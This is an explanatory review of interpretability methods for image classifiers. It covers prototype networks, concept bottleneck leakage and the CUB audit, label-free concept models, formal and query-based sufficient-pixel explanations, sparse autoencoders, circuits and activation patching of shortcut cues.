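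So the networks relied heavily on compression, like the encoders that Stojnić and colleagues tested, and the prototypes didn't show it. A user would have seen two birds' heads side by side and found the match convincing. When Hoffmann and colleagues instead compressed random training photographs of every species, accuracy was 75 to 78% on both test sets and the similarities became steadier, but this remedy works only for shortcuts that the developer has already thought of.

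They object only that a prototype match shows which parts the network treats as similar without showing in what respect. *This Looks Like That, Because ... Explaining Prototypes for Interpretable Image Recognition (2020)* had already proposed adding an explanation to each prototype after training. This addresses the right question, but because the explanation is post-hoc, it needs its own test of faithfulness. Restricting the network's view at each position to a small patch, as a BagNet does, would at least guarantee that the displayed part was the part compared, but it wouldn't help with JPEG traces, which lie in the same pixels as the bird.

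### Putting names to the evidence

A concept bottleneck model gives each piece of evidence a name, which specifies the respect in which images are similar. Koh and colleagues introduced the modern version in 2020. One network gives each concept on a fixed list a score between 0 and 1, and a second, usually simpler, model classifies the image using only those scores.

Training requires concept labels as well as class labels. If *c*ⱼ is 1 when concept *j* is present and 0 when it is absent, and *ĉ*ⱼ is the network's score for it, then

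concept loss = −Σⱼ [*c*ⱼ log *ĉ*ⱼ + (1 − *c*ⱼ) log(1 − *ĉ*ⱼ)].

In sequential training, the program first minimises the concept loss, then freezes the concept network and trains the label predictor on its scores. In joint training, it minimises the concept loss and the label loss together, so errors in predicting the label also change how the network computes the concepts.

The design allows a person to correct the model. In an invented example, a label predictor computes the log-odds of pneumonia (the logarithm of the probability of illness divided by the probability of health) as

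−3 + 4 × (cloudy patch) + 2 × (fluid).

For one X-ray, the concept network outputs 0.3 for the cloudy patch and 0.5 for fluid, which gives log-odds of −0.8, or a probability of 31%. If a radiologist clearly sees a cloudy patch and changes the 0.3 to 1, the log-odds rise to 2 and the probability to 88%. Brightening a region of a heatmap, by contrast, doesn't change the prediction.

### How extra information leaks through

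The correction makes sense only if the score for "cloudy patch" measures cloudy patches. Leakage occurs when concept scores carry information about the label beyond what the concepts' names describe.

Suppose a hospital tag predicts pneumonia, and joint training produces a network that outputs 0.05 for "cloudy patch" when an X-ray has neither a cloudy patch nor a tag, and 0.15 when it has only the tag. Both outputs correctly round to "no". But if the label predictor computes the log-odds of pneumonia as −4 + 40 × (cloudy patch), the patient without the tag gets −2, or a 12% probability, and the patient with it gets +2, or 88%. The tag causes the entire difference, which concept accuracy wouldn't reveal even if it were perfect.

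Rounding the scores before they reach the label predictor fixes this example, since both patients would get the same probability. But with many concepts, the pattern of yes and no answers can still identify the class. Saralajew, Pastor and colleagues (2026), in *Auditing Where Concept Bottleneck Accuracy Comes From on CUB*, point out that this happens easily when every image of a species has the same concept labels. A network can recognise the species by any means and then output that species' standard list of concepts.

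Researchers disagree about how much leakage matters. Saralajew and colleagues cite an argument by Espinosa Zarlenga that some leakage is necessary when the list of concepts is incomplete, because the label depends on things the list leaves out. The argument is reasonable if the aim is accuracy, but a doctor who reads the concepts as the full reason for a diagnosis would still be misled unless she knew what else the model used and how much it mattered.

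### Concepts read from the wrong region

A concept score can also be accurate and free of leakage in the narrow sense, yet come from the wrong part of the image. If nearly all birds with red wings in the training set also have black heads, a network can score "red wing" by detecting a black head.

Saralajew and colleagues review several studies which found that a concept's score often doesn't depend on the part of the image the concept refers to. Margeloiu and colleagues drew heatmaps for concepts such as wing pattern and leg colour, and the heatmaps covered the whole bird. Heatmaps are weak evidence by themselves, but later tests supported the same conclusion. Huang and colleagues checked whether each concept's strongest response fell near the right part of the bird, and most concepts failed on all eight networks tested. Raman and colleagues masked regions of the photographs, and concept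 accuracy changed by at most 3.5 points, whether or not the masked region was the relevant one. Jeon and colleagues deleted the region a concept referred to, and the scores kept 87 to 90% of their value.

### The audit of CUB

In October 2026, Saralajew and colleagues published an audit of CUB, the standard test for concept bottlenecks. CUB has 312 yes-or-no attributes for each photograph, each marked by a single paid annotator. Koh and colleagues reduced these to 112 concepts and gave every photograph of a species the majority label for each concept. Most later models have learned from these labels, so a photograph of a sparrow with its legs hidden in the grass is still labelled with a leg colour.

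These species-level labels agree with the annotators' labels for individual photographs only 82% of the time. If the annotators were right, a network that reported only what was visible would score about 82% against the species-level labels. Concept bottleneck models score about 95%. Concept accuracy that high on CUB is a warning sign, because a model can reach it only by predicting features that are typical of the species but not visible in the photograph.

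To test how well the concepts alone identify a species, the researchers then trained several classifiers on the annotators' answers for each photograph, without the photograph. The best was right 37.5% of the time, while concept bottleneck models commonly exceed 70%. The 37.5% isn't a strict upper limit, because the annotators made mistakes and yes-or-no answers leave out differences of degree that a network could measure, but the gap is still large enough to need an explanation.

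Part of the explanation is that some models bypass their concepts. A concept embedding model gives each concept a list of internal numbers as well as a visible score, and computes the label from the lists. With species-level labels, one such model named 76.9% of the species correctly, but a simple classifier given only its visible scores named 69.7%. With labels for individual photographs, the figures were 67.5% and 52.2%. The gaps for the ordinary concept bottleneck were only 3.6 and 1.0 points, so most of its accuracy does come from its scores. That leaves the question of how those scores came to contain so much information about the species.

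The researchers trained concept networks that differed in how much of the photograph each position could use. They then froze each network and measured how well a simple classifier could identify the species from the network's concept scores.

| Network | Width of the area behind each position | Concept accuracy | Species accuracy from the scores |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | Most or all of the image | 95.8% | 72.1% |
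| BagNet | 33 pixels | 90.4% | 42.8% |
| BagNet | 17 pixels | 84.0% | 32.0% |
| BagNet | 9 pixels | 76.2% | 15.9% |

Saralajew and colleagues conclude that most of the species information in the ResNet-50's scores came from outside the local patch. Training the 33-pixel network jointly on concepts and species raised species accuracy to 55.0% but lowered concept accuracy to 70.6%, as one would expect if the label loss had turned the concept scores into signals for the species.

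The drop from 72.1% to 42.8% may overstate the effect of distant cues. Changing the network alters more than patch width, as the researchers acknowledge, and the BagNets were also worse at detecting concepts. The closeness of 42.8% to the 37.5% reference also proves little, because equal amounts of information can differ in content.

Further tests on the 33-pixel network show that its concept scores often came from the wrong part of the bird. Each score comes from one known patch, so the researchers could check whether that patch lay near the right part. After training on species-level labels, it did for 80% of head concepts but only 18% of body concepts. The network was mostly using the head, which is the best clue to the species, to score concepts about the body, wings and tail. Training on labels for individual photographs lowered the figure for head concepts to 59% and raised it for body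 concepts to 46%, but it was only 8% for the tail and 4% for the legs.

Finally, they blurred the part each concept referred to. The 33-pixel network's scores fell by an average of 0.437 on a scale from −1 to 1, and by much less when the blur covered a random area. The concept embedding model's scores fell by 0.034 on a scale from 0 to 1, although the blur changed its predicted species in 19.4% of cases. A user comparing its concept scores before and after the blur would have found almost nothing to explain the change in species.

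The blurring test is possible because the concepts have names. If a concept is called "curved beak", hiding the beak should lower the score, but a tester can't make such a prediction from an unnamed internal value. The test also requires knowing where the beak is. CUB marks the locations of 15 bird parts, and few other datasets have part labels this detailed.

Wrongly grounded scores can also make a model harder to correct. If the score for "curved beak" really tracks the species, the label predictor learns to use it as evidence for the species. A person who looks at the beak and changes the score is then entering a value that means something different from what the score represented in training. The audit doesn't measure how often such corrections go wrong.

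### Concepts with pictures attached

Colamonaco, Debot and colleagues (2026), in *Prototype-Grounded Concept Models for Verifiable Concept Alignment*, combine the two families, so that each concept has example pictures that people can inspect. Their model classifies an image in four steps:

1. A separate program cuts the image into parts, such as a person's hair or one object on a table.
2. The network matches each part to the most similar of its learned prototypes.
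3. It looks up the prototype in a table that lists a picture and a set of concepts for each one, for example a patch of hair with "blond hair" and "wavy hair".
4. It computes the label from the concepts, rounded to yes or no.

The table defines what a concept means to the model. If "brown hair" appears beside only two pictures, an image part counts as brown hair only if it matches one of them. A person who finds a wrong entry can edit or delete it. To test this, the researchers trained the model on coloured digits with some deliberately wrong concept labels. Deleting the faulty prototypes raised concept accuracy from 92.9% to 96.9%, and correcting their entries raised it from 92.8% to 97.8%. One correction can also repair several concepts in an image, because it can rule out every prototype that disagrees with it.

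The model's design also partly addresses the objection about hidden similarity. To keep a prototype from containing information that its picture doesn't show, the network converts each prototype into a picture and recomputes the prototype's numbers from that picture. Halfway through training, it also replaces each prototype with the closest real image part. The numbers can therefore contain only what the picture contains. But a picture can contain JPEG traces that people don't notice, and an opaque network still computes which picture a new part resembles. Colamonaco and colleagues define a concept as "looks like" this picture or that one, so their definition has the same difficulty that Hoffmann and colleagues found in ProtoPNet.

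The model lost little accuracy. On photographs of celebrities' faces, it scored 83.0%, compared with 84.0% for an ordinary concept bottleneck and 84.7% for an unrestricted network. On CUB, the figures were 63.4%, 63.6% and 64.5%. However, the researchers didn't cut the CUB photographs into parts, so each prototype is a whole bird. The table can show that a bird with a red wing resembles another bird with a red wing, but not that the wing was the reason. The method therefore helps least with location on CUB, the dataset where the audit found the problem.

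### Concepts from a vision-language model

All of these concept bottlenecks need concept labels, which are expensive. Label-free versions get their concepts from other models. Xie, Cai and colleagues (2026) describe the usual method in *Hierarchical, Interpretable, Label-Free Concept Bottleneck Model*. The language model GPT-4 lists the most important features for recognising each class and the things most often seen around it. A filter removes phrases that are too long, are too close to the class name, or seem to match few images. CLIP, a model trained to match images with captions, then scores how well each image fits each remaining phrase, and these scores replace the human labels in training.

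CLIP's measurements can be very poor. In *Clarity*, Panousis and Marcos (2026) compared them with the annotators' answers for all 312 CUB attributes. Two versions of CLIP had AUCs of 0.540 and 0.565, where guessing gives 0.5, while predictors trained on human concept labels had AUCs of 0.882 and 0.859. CLIP did better on photographs of scenes, at about 0.74, probably because scene attributes are less specialised than the colour of a bird's underparts.

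Poor concepts didn't prevent accurate classification. Panousis and Marcos built models that switch on only some of the concepts for each image. One that used CLIP's scores named the species correctly 83.2% of the time, but only 15% of the concepts it switched on were present according to the annotators. In the two examples the paper shows, annotators had marked 28 and 30 of the 312 attributes, so if those birds are typical, concepts picked at random would be right about 9% of the time. A model of the same design that used the trained predictor named the species correctly less often, 80.0% of the time, but 34% of the concepts it switched on were present.

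This may happen because these models choose which concepts to switch on from CLIP's full description of the image, not from the concept scores. The choice can therefore carry information about the species, just as a selector can signal the label through its choice of pixels. A list of 50 mostly wrong concepts may look like a description of a Brewer blackbird but work as a code for that label.

People seem to notice when the concepts are wrong. In one study, 50 people judged from the listed concepts whether a model had classified an image correctly. Average trust in a model rose with the share of its concepts that were right (a correlation of 0.94), but had a slight negative correlation with the model's accuracy. These correlations compare averages for the tested models, so they don't show how often a person spotted a particular error.

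### Concepts that nobody named

Other systems discover their concepts without concept labels or text. ProtoPNet uses only class labels, while *DisParQ* (Pardyl, Gairola and colleagues, October 2026) uses no labels. DisParQ builds on DINOv2, a widely used encoder trained on images alone, and leaves its weights unchanged. It learns a dictionary of 1,024 concepts, each defined by a list of numbers. For every image, it selects at most 16 concepts, assigns each location to exactly one of them, and adds a code for how that concept looks in the image, such as the type of wheel. A small transformer then reconstructs DINOv2's summary of the image from this description alone. If the reconstruction is accurate, the description has kept most of the information that a classifier needs, and a simple classifier trained on class labels can use the reconstructed summary.

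The concepts are fairly recognisable. In a study, 120 participants saw examples of a concept and picked the matching region in a new image from four options, so guessing would give 25%. They were right 69% of the time for DisParQ, 60% for PIP-Net (an older prototype network) and 53% for CFM (a dictionary of concepts drawn from a version of CLIP). This partly addresses the worry that prototypes match in ways people can't follow, but a person can identify the region without knowing what in it affected the label.

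But the reasoning after the concepts is harder to check than ProtoPNet's weighted vote, because a small transformer mixes the whole description before the classifier receives it. Pardyl and colleagues explain a prediction by removing one concept at a time and recording how the score changes, so the explanation comes from intervening on the model rather than reading the terms of a sum. Accuracy fell by 12.2 points without the appearance codes, so much of what distinguishes the classes lies in codes that nobody has named. The researchers also warn that even coherent concepts may encode shortcuts.

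### A small gap in accuracy is ambiguous

The table compares some of these models with unrestricted counterparts built on the same or a similar network. The figures are comparable only within a row, because the networks and image preparation differ between rows.

| Model | Source of its concepts | Dataset | Accuracy | Black-box counterpart |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ProtoPNet on ResNet-152 | Discovered, using class labels | CUB, cropped | 78.0% | 81.5% |
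| Concept bottleneck | Human concept labels | CUB | 63.6% | 64.5% |
| Prototype-grounded concepts | Human concept labels | CUB | 63.4% | 64.5% |
| CFM | Discovered in CLIP | ImageNet | 78.9% | 80.2% |
| DisParQ | Discovered in DINOv2 | CUB | 89.4% | 90.4% |
| DisParQ | Discovered in DINOv2 | ImageNet | 83.2% | 83.4% |

These results support Rudin's claim that developers can build some forms of interpretability into image models with little loss of accuracy. The latest accuracy gaps between these models and black boxes are about one point or less on several datasets, so accuracy is now a weaker reason to prefer a black box.

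Yet a small accuracy gap between a concept bottleneck and an unrestricted network can also mean that the bottleneck restricts very little. On CUB, the annotators' concepts support an accuracy of about 37.5%, so a bottleneck that nearly matches an unrestricted network must be using other information. When Saralajew and colleagues closed every route they had identified for such information, species accuracy was 42.8% with species-level labels and 25.2% with labels for individual photographs. Relying on these particular concepts therefore reduces accuracy, though a richer and more accurate list might reduce it less. If a developer reports only the accuracy, readers can't tell whether it comes from a good list of concepts or from information that bypasses them.

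### Where the guidance went

Label-free concept models don't need anyone to mark concepts in the training images, but they still get explicit guidance about what should matter from GPT-4's list of concepts and the captions people wrote for CLIP's training images. This guidance is much cheaper than annotators' labels, but it is harder to inspect. An annotator who marks a wing as red has at least looked at that bird, whereas GPT-4 lists what is usually true of a species, and CLIP's scores for bird attributes are barely better than guesses.

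The prompts can also introduce shortcuts. Xie and colleagues ask the language model what is commonly seen around a class, which can lead to surroundings being used as evidence. For a wolf, these might well include snow. A user could see snow among the named concepts and object to it, but the prompt would still have steered the classifier towards a feature that a careful developer would want it to ignore.

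DisParQ comes closer to removing explicit guidance. Nobody specifies which parts of a bird matter, although its concepts still depend on which images DINOv2 and DisParQ learned from and on general preferences, such as one for compact regions. The class labels then determine how much each part counts. But nobody has checked the concepts in advance, so someone who wants to know whether a classifier uses the right ones has to examine up to 1,024 unnamed parts and decide which should count as evidence for each class.

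## Can the network's computation be checked directly, by proof or by tracing?

An auditor who has a network's weights can examine the computation itself instead of relying on a heatmap or a list of concepts. She can try to prove that certain pixels determine the prediction, or trace how information about a cue moves through the layers. Proofs give firmer results, but so far they work only for small networks and tiny changes to the image. Tracing works on full-size networks, though its results hold only for the images tested.

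### Proving that some pixels are enough

An ordinary test tries some altered images and can miss the one that matters. A verifier is a program that reasons about a network's arithmetic and covers every altered image within a stated range. Bassan, Elboher and colleagues (2025), in *Explaining, Fast and Slow*, use one to find sufficient sets. Let *x* be the image, *S* a set of pixels and ε the largest change allowed to any other pixel. *S* is sufficient if

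class(*x*′) = class(*x*) for every image *x*′ with *x*′ᵢ = *x*ᵢ for all *i* in *S*, and |*x*′ᵢ − *x*ᵢ| ≤ ε for every other *i*.

The set of all pixels always meets this condition, so researchers look for a *minimal* sufficient set, which stops being sufficient if any one pixel leaves it. The standard method is deletion:

1. Start with every pixel in *S*.
2. Pick a pixel and use the verifier to check whether *S* would still be sufficient without it.
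3. If so, remove the pixel. If not, keep it.
4. Repeat until every pixel has had its turn.

The algorithm needs only one pass through the pixels. If fixing a group of pixels doesn't determine the label, fixing only some of them can't either, so any pixel the algorithm keeps will still be needed at the end.

The answer depends on the order in which the algorithm tries the inputs. Suppose a network receives three yes-or-no inputs from an X-ray, where *a* is a hospital tag and *b* and *c* are signs of lung disease. It outputs "ill" if 2*a* + *b* + *c* ≥ 2. In this patient all three are 1, and each may change to 0. If the algorithm tries *a* first, it removes *a*, because *b* and *c* alone add up to 2. It must then keep both *b* and *c*, because either one alone gives only 1, so the result is {*b*, *c*}. If the algorithm starts with *b* or *c*, the result is {*a*}.

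Both results are correct, and neither set contains the other. *FAME* (Boumazouza, Elsaleh and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes a minimal set from a *minimum* one, which has the fewest members of all. Here the minimum set is {*a*}, but the deletion algorithm may not find it.

The proof shows only that the tag makes no difference while both signs are present. For a patient with one sign, the tag decides the answer, so an auditor who received {*b*, *c*} might wrongly conclude that the network ignored the tag. To rule out any reliance on the tag, the verifier would have to search for two inputs that differ only in the tag and get different labels, which it can do only if someone asks about the tag.

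The order in which pixels are removed also matters for large images. Bassan and colleagues start with the pixels to which the score is least sensitive, since these are the easiest to remove. Boumazouza and colleagues object that this is circular, because choosing a good order requires knowing which pixels matter, which is what the explanation should reveal.

### How a verifier covers every image in a range

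Bassan and colleagues give an example with three inputs, 0, 1 and 1, for which a small network scores class 1 at 15 and class 2 at 46. To check whether the last two inputs are sufficient for the class 2 prediction, the verifier holds them fixed and lets the first vary from 0 to 1. One hidden unit multiplies the inputs by 2, 2 and 1 and adds the results, so its value lies between 3 and 5. Carrying such ranges through the network gives 15 to 22 for class 1 and 46 to 55 for class 2. The last two inputs are therefore sufficient, because class 2 scores higher wherever the first input falls between 0 and 1.

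In deeper networks this simple method often fails. It treats units as if they could vary independently, so the ranges widen from layer to layer and may overlap even when the label can't change. Exact methods avoid this, but the problem is NP-complete, so no known method is fast in every case. The deletion algorithm also needs a separate check for each pixel, or 784 checks for a 28-by-28 image.

Bassan and colleagues save time by merging units that behave alike and widening the ranges to allow for the error. In a simplified version of their example, merging three hidden units into one gives ranges of 12 to 28 and 31 to 59. These still don't overlap, so the last two inputs are sufficient for the original network too. With only the third input fixed, the merged network gives 4 to 28 and 17 to 59. These ranges overlap, but the merging may have caused that, so the result is inconclusive. The program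 then splits one unit off, which narrows the ranges to 8 to 22 and 37 to 55 and proves that the third input is sufficient alone.

FAME saves time by removing pixels in batches. Two pixels that can each be removed alone can't always be removed together. In the X-ray example, the algorithm could remove either *a* or *b* first, but not both, because *c* alone isn't sufficient. FAME therefore calculates how much removing each pixel could help each wrong class in the worst case, and keeps the total below the right class's certified lead.

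Boumazouza and colleagues give an example with leads of 10 over one wrong class and 20 over another. Removing one pixel could reduce these leads by 2 and 8, a second by 7 and 4, and a third by 3 and 3. FAME removes the third pixel first because it could use up at most 30% of either lead, compared with 40% for the first pixel and 70% for the second. Removing the first pixel as well brings the total possible reductions to 5 and 11. Removing the second too would bring the reduction against the first class to 12, more than the lead of 10, so FAME keeps it. FAME then recalculates the possible reductions, which may now be smaller, and tries again.

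### What the proofs have reached

The table shows average times per image, with ε on a brightness scale from 0 to 1. The two methods can't be ranked by these times because the networks differ too much.

| Method | Network | Images | ε | Time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Merging units | 7 hidden layers of 200 units | Digits, 28 × 28 | 0.01 | 2 minutes |
| Merging units | 2 convolutional layers and 3 others | Objects, 32 × 32 | 0.001 | 20 minutes |
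| Merging units | 2 convolutional layers and 2 others | Traffic signs, 32 × 32 | 0.01 | 2.8 hours |
| FAME | 2 hidden layers of 10 units | Digits, 28 × 28 | 0.05 | 9 seconds |
| FAME | 2 convolutional layers and 2 others | Traffic signs, 32 × 32 | 0.01 | 7 seconds |
| FAME | ResNet-2B: 5 convolutional layers and 2 others | Objects, 32 × 32 | 0.008 | 32 minutes |

Merging units cut the time by 36% to 56% compared with running the verifier on the full network. FAME's sets are sufficient but may not be minimal, because its bounds are approximate. Using an exact verifier to finish reducing the sets raised the time for the traffic-sign network in the table from 7 to 138 seconds. On one of the four networks tested, FAME's sets were larger than those of VeriX+, the leading earlier method (333 pixels against 313), although Boumazouza and colleagues write that FAME consistently gives smaller sets.

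ResNet-2B is the most demanding case, and exact methods ran out of time or memory on it. FAME's repeated rounds removed an average of 476 of the 1,024 pixels, compared with fewer than six in a single round. The complete procedure adds steps that are supposed to remove more pixels, but the paper reports an average of only 241 for it and doesn't explain the difference.

A 224-by-224-pixel photograph has 49 times as many pixels as these object images, and the networks that classify such photographs are far larger. The proved sets are also hard for people to read. When Bassan and colleagues stopped the search after a fixed time, the sets still contained, on average, 204 of the 784 pixels in a digit image and 308 of the 1,024 in an object image.

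Proof catches mistakes that sampling misses. Bassan and colleagues checked the sets produced by Anchors and SIS, two methods that look for sufficient pixels by trying altered images. At most 25% of either method's sets were sufficient on digit images, and at most 3% on object images. Anchors aims only for a high probability that the label will stay the same, so its sets can still be useful if they fail this stricter test, but users shouldn't treat them as guarantees.

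The small range is a more serious limitation than the small networks. Suppose a network answers "ill" whenever a tag is brighter than 0.5 and ignores the rest of the X-ray. If the tag's brightness is 1 and ε is 0.01, no permitted change affects the answer, so the minimal sufficient set is empty. The proof is correct, but it doesn't identify the tag, even though the prediction depends entirely on it.

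If the range were wide enough to erase the tag, the sufficient set would have to include the tag. But a wider range loosens the verifier's bounds, and it can enlarge the smallest sufficient set but never shrink it. It also adds many images that no scanner would produce, such as an intact tag surrounded by random noise, and a pixel may stay in the set only because of one of these images. Researchers developed most of these tools to check whether imperceptible noise can change a label, and small ranges suit that question. To look for shortcuts, a user needs the verifier to cover realistic changes, such as removing the tag and restoring the background, and must first describe those changes mathematically.

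### Proofs about prototypes

Prototype networks score classes with a weighted sum of similarities to stored examples. This makes part of the proof easier, because bounding the sum doesn't require a verifier for the whole network. In *Formal Abductive Latent Explanations for Prototype-Based Networks*, Soria, Chihani and colleagues (2025) therefore look for a sufficient set of similarities instead of pixels.

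Their example distinguishes emperor penguins from royal penguins with five prototypes. The names are only for the reader, since the network has no names for them.

| Prototype | Similarity | Weight for emperor | Weight for royal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Emperor beak | 1 | 10 | 0 |
| Emperor neck patch | 3 | 10 | 0 |
| Black back, white belly | 1 | 7 | 5 |
| Royal beak | 8 | 0 | 10 |
| Royal crest | 2 | 0 | 15 |

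The scores are 47 for emperor and 115 for royal. A user who sees only the strongest match would read that the bird is a royal penguin because of its beak. But another picture could have the same similarity of 8 for the royal beak, with 6 for the emperor beak and 7 for the neck patch. Its scores would be 137 for emperor and 115 for royal, so the network would classify it as an emperor penguin even though the strongest match was still the royal beak.

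Adding the next strongest match, the neck patch with a similarity of 3, is enough for a proof. Every prototype left out must then have a similarity between 0 and 3. In the worst case for the royal penguin, the emperor beak and the black back both reach 3 and the royal crest is 0. The emperor score is then 30 + 30 + 21 = 81 and the royal score is 15 + 80 = 95, so royal still wins. This explanation includes evidence against the answer because the proof depends on that evidence being weak.

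The method can also use the distances between prototypes, which are known in advance. If part of an image is at distance 1 from one prototype, and that prototype is at distance 5 from a second, then by the triangle inequality the part must be between 4 and 6 from the second. These bounds can rule out strong matches without listing them.

Proofs for real networks needed far more than two matches, with averages of 25 for cars, 41 for small pictures of objects and 239 for birds. ProtoPNet's users typically see about ten, and only handwritten digits needed fewer than that. Soria and colleagues conclude that nearly all of the usual explanations are misleading. This conclusion is fair if users think the ten matches determine the network's answer, but too strong if they treat the matches as a summary of the largest terms.

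The version that uses distances gave even longer explanations for birds. It needed an average of 671 pairs of image parts and prototypes for correct predictions, and all 98,000 possible pairs for wrong ones. An unusually long proof might therefore be a sign that a prediction is doubtful, even if the proof is too long for anyone to read.

In *Beyond L2* (Soria, Grastien and colleagues, 2026), the researchers extend the method to other kinds of prototype network. Many newer designs measure similarity by the cosine of the angle between two lists of numbers, and the usual "cosine distance" doesn't obey the triangle inequality. They therefore use a corresponding rule for angles. If an image part has a similarity of *s* to one prototype, and that prototype has a similarity of *t* to another, then the part's similarity to the other lies within

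*st* ± √(1 − *s*²) √(1 − *t*²).

With *s* = 0.9 and *t* = 0.1, for example, it lies between about −0.34 and 0.52.

The advantage of these proofs over the pixel proofs is that they cover every image with the stated similarities, however different its pixels are. But they take the similarities as given, so they would apply equally to a real match and to the false match between a head and a stomach that Hoffmann and colleagues produced.

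### Querying instead of proving

*Sufficient, Necessary and Complete Causal Explanations in Image Classification* (Kelly and Chockler, 2025) describes a program that searches for a small set of pixels that produces the original label when a fixed colour covers everything else. The program covers parts of the image and runs the network, without using a verifier or needing access to the weights. On a full-size ResNet-50, computing all of the paper's types of explanation took about six seconds per image.

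The method is fast because it uses a weaker definition of sufficiency. A proved sufficient set must work for every permitted value of the other pixels, while Kelly and Chockler's basic explanation must work only when the others are covered. In one of their examples, a few pixels from a photograph of a ladybird were enough for the network to label it "ladybug", and so was the whole photograph. But adding 10 or 20 more of the photograph's pixels to those few (the paper gives both numbers) changed the label to "eft", a young newt.

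They also prove that the definition of a causal explanation is equivalent to the logical one. This holds only if an explanation passes with every filling that the logical definition allows. A program that runs a large network for six seconds can check only a few of these fillings, so its output isn't a proof.

Queries can also test whether a set of pixels is necessary, meaning that covering it changes the label. A set that is both sufficient and necessary is *complete*. In one photograph, the network recognised a washbasin with a confidence of 0.6. A tiny set of pixels was sufficient for that label but gave a confidence of only 0.04. A larger, complete set gave 0.76, and covering it changed the label to "toilet seat". Reproducing the original confidence exactly required 82% of the image, because some pixels outside the complete set had lowered the confidence.

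These results rest on a weaker definition, but they are still useful for checking a hospital's classifier, because covering a whole tag is a more realistic change than altering every pixel by 1%. The covering colour can affect the answer, as in deletion tests of heatmaps, but Kelly and Chockler let the user replace the colour with another image.

### Tracing features and circuits

Researchers in mechanistic interpretability try to explain how a network's internal parts produce its output. They call a pattern that the network represents, such as a curve or a dog's ear, a *feature*. A *circuit* is a group of connected parts that together perform a step, such as combining windows and wheels into evidence for a car.

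Researchers often use feature visualisation to see what a unit responds to. A program starts from random noise and repeatedly adjusts the pixels to increase the unit's response, until it has a picture of what seems to excite the unit most. But in *Don't Trust Your Eyes* (2023), Geirhos, Zimmermann and colleagues built networks whose visualisations showed arbitrary pictures unrelated to how the units responded to photographs. They also found that ordinary networks process these synthetic pictures very differently from photographs. A visualisation can therefore correctly show what excites a unit most and still be a poor guide to how the unit responds to an X-ray.

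Real photographs can help people predict a unit's behaviour, but progress in computer vision hasn't made this easier. In *Scale Alone Does Not Improve Mechanistic Interpretability in Vision Models* (Zimmermann, Klein and Brendel, 2023), participants saw examples that activated a unit strongly and weakly, then chose which of two new images would activate it more. More than 130,000 responses, covering 767 units in nine networks, showed no benefit from larger networks or training sets. None of the networks was easier to interpret than GoogLeNet, from 2014. The experiment checks predictions against the units' real responses, but it tests units one at a time, and a network may spread a feature over many units.

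Sparse autoencoders try to recover such features. If *h* is the list of values in one layer, the autoencoder approximates it as

*ĥ* = *b* + Σₖ *a*ₖ*d*ₖ,

where each *d*ₖ is a fixed direction from a large dictionary, *b* is a constant list, and *a*ₖ is the amount of that direction in the present image. Training typically minimises

‖*h* − *ĥ*‖² + λ Σₖ |*a*ₖ|.

The first term rewards accuracy. The second pushes most of the amounts to zero, so each image uses only a few directions. Researchers look at the images with the largest *a*ₖ and give the direction a name, such as "metal token". They can then set *a*ₖ to zero, run the rest of the network and see whether the prediction changes.

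That last step matters because the name is only a guess based on a few images. The dictionary can also miss a shortcut, since *ĥ* leaves out part of *h* and the shortcut may be in that part. The network alone doesn't determine the dictionary either. *Archetypal SAE* (Fel, Lubana and colleagues, 2025) reports that training sparse autoencoders on similar data can produce sharply different dictionaries, and proposes a more stable version. So if no direction in a dictionary seems to represent the token, that is weak evidence that the network ignores it.

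Circuit research goes further by testing which connections matter. *Seeing Through Circuits* (Żukowska, Stammer and colleagues, 2026) applies this approach to vision transformers. A common test in this field keeps the proposed circuit intact and replaces the network's other internal values with values from other images. If the output stays the same, the circuit is sufficient for the images tested. Such a circuit resembles a sufficient set of pixels, but the evidence for it comes from samples rather than a proof.

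Circuits can be incomplete in the same way as the set {*b*, *c*}. Suppose a network has separate routes for the tag and for a shadow in the lung, and either is enough for it to answer "pneumonia". A circuit containing only the shadow route would pass the test on every X-ray that shows the shadow. To expose the tag route, a researcher has to disable the shadow circuit and check whether the network still answers "pneumonia".

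### A cue that spreads through the network

Activation replacement, also called activation patching, tests where a network carries a piece of information. The researcher runs the network on two versions of an image, copies some internal values from one run into the other, and lets the computation continue. In their preprint *Inference Dynamics*, Wang and Lu (2026) use this method to study how long a cue's influence stays where the cue entered the network.

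They start with an image and an edited copy without the cue, and keep only pairs in which removing the cue clearly lowers the score for the predicted class. At a chosen layer, they take the values at the cue's location from the run without the cue and insert them into the original run. They call the share of the cue's effect that this removes *withdrawability*:

*W* = (*S*_original − *S*_replaced) / (*S*_original − *S*_without cue).

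Suppose a score is 10 with the cue and 4 without it. If replacing the values in an early layer lowers the score to 5, *W* is 5/6, or 0.83. If the same replacement in a late layer lowers it only to 9, *W* is 0.17. Wang and Lu also measure *locality*, the share of the total difference between the two runs that is still at the cue's location. They call the cue "locked in" at the first layer where *W* drops below a threshold and remains below it for several layers.

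The researchers tested a ResNet-50 and a vision transformer on two datasets with artificial shortcuts. Waterbirds pairs kinds of birds with land or water backgrounds, and UrbanCars pairs kinds of cars with both a background and another object. In the table, depth runs from 0 at the input to 1 at the output, and the last column compares accuracy on the worst subgroup when they replaced values before and after lock-in.

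| Dataset | Network | Pairs with lock-in | Median depth | Advantage of acting earlier |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds | ResNet-50 | 90.8% | 0.61 | 7.4 points |
| Waterbirds | Transformer | 93.1% | 0.57 | 8.6 points |
| UrbanCars | ResNet-50 | 86.2% | 0.66 | 6.1 points |
| UrbanCars | Transformer | 89.4% | 0.62 | 7.0 points |

In 80% to 89% of pairs, locality declined before withdrawability. So for part of the computation in those pairs, the cue's traces had spread, but resetting the cue's original location still removed most of its effect.

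The paper's subtitle claims that classifiers "keep using visual cues after they are removed". Here, "removed" means that the researchers have reset one location inside the network. A cue that was in the image still has influence after this reset, but if the cue is missing from the image, it has no influence, because the network keeps no information from the earlier picture. Wang and Lu define lock-in as the point when resetting the original location is no longer enough to undo the effect, though the effect may still be reversible.

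Some of this spreading follows from the design of the networks. Each convolutional layer mixes neighbouring positions. In a standard vision transformer, the final label comes from a separate "class token" that collects information from all the patches. Once the class token has collected the cue, resetting the patches can't remove it from the token, and resetting them after the last layer can't change the answer. It is therefore unsurprising that *W* eventually falls for the transformer. The measured depth and its variation between images are more informative. For the transformer on Waterbirds, the middle half of the pairs became locked in at depths between 0.50 and 0.65.

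Replacement also leaves the altered layer with values from two images, a combination the network may never produce on a real picture. Other patching experiments share this weakness. The problem is smaller when the replacement values come from an almost identical image than when the values are set to zero, but it isn't eliminated.

The result is still another reason to be cautious about heatmaps drawn from late layers. Erasing a bright position might not remove the cue, and a position that looks unrelated to the cue may carry its influence.

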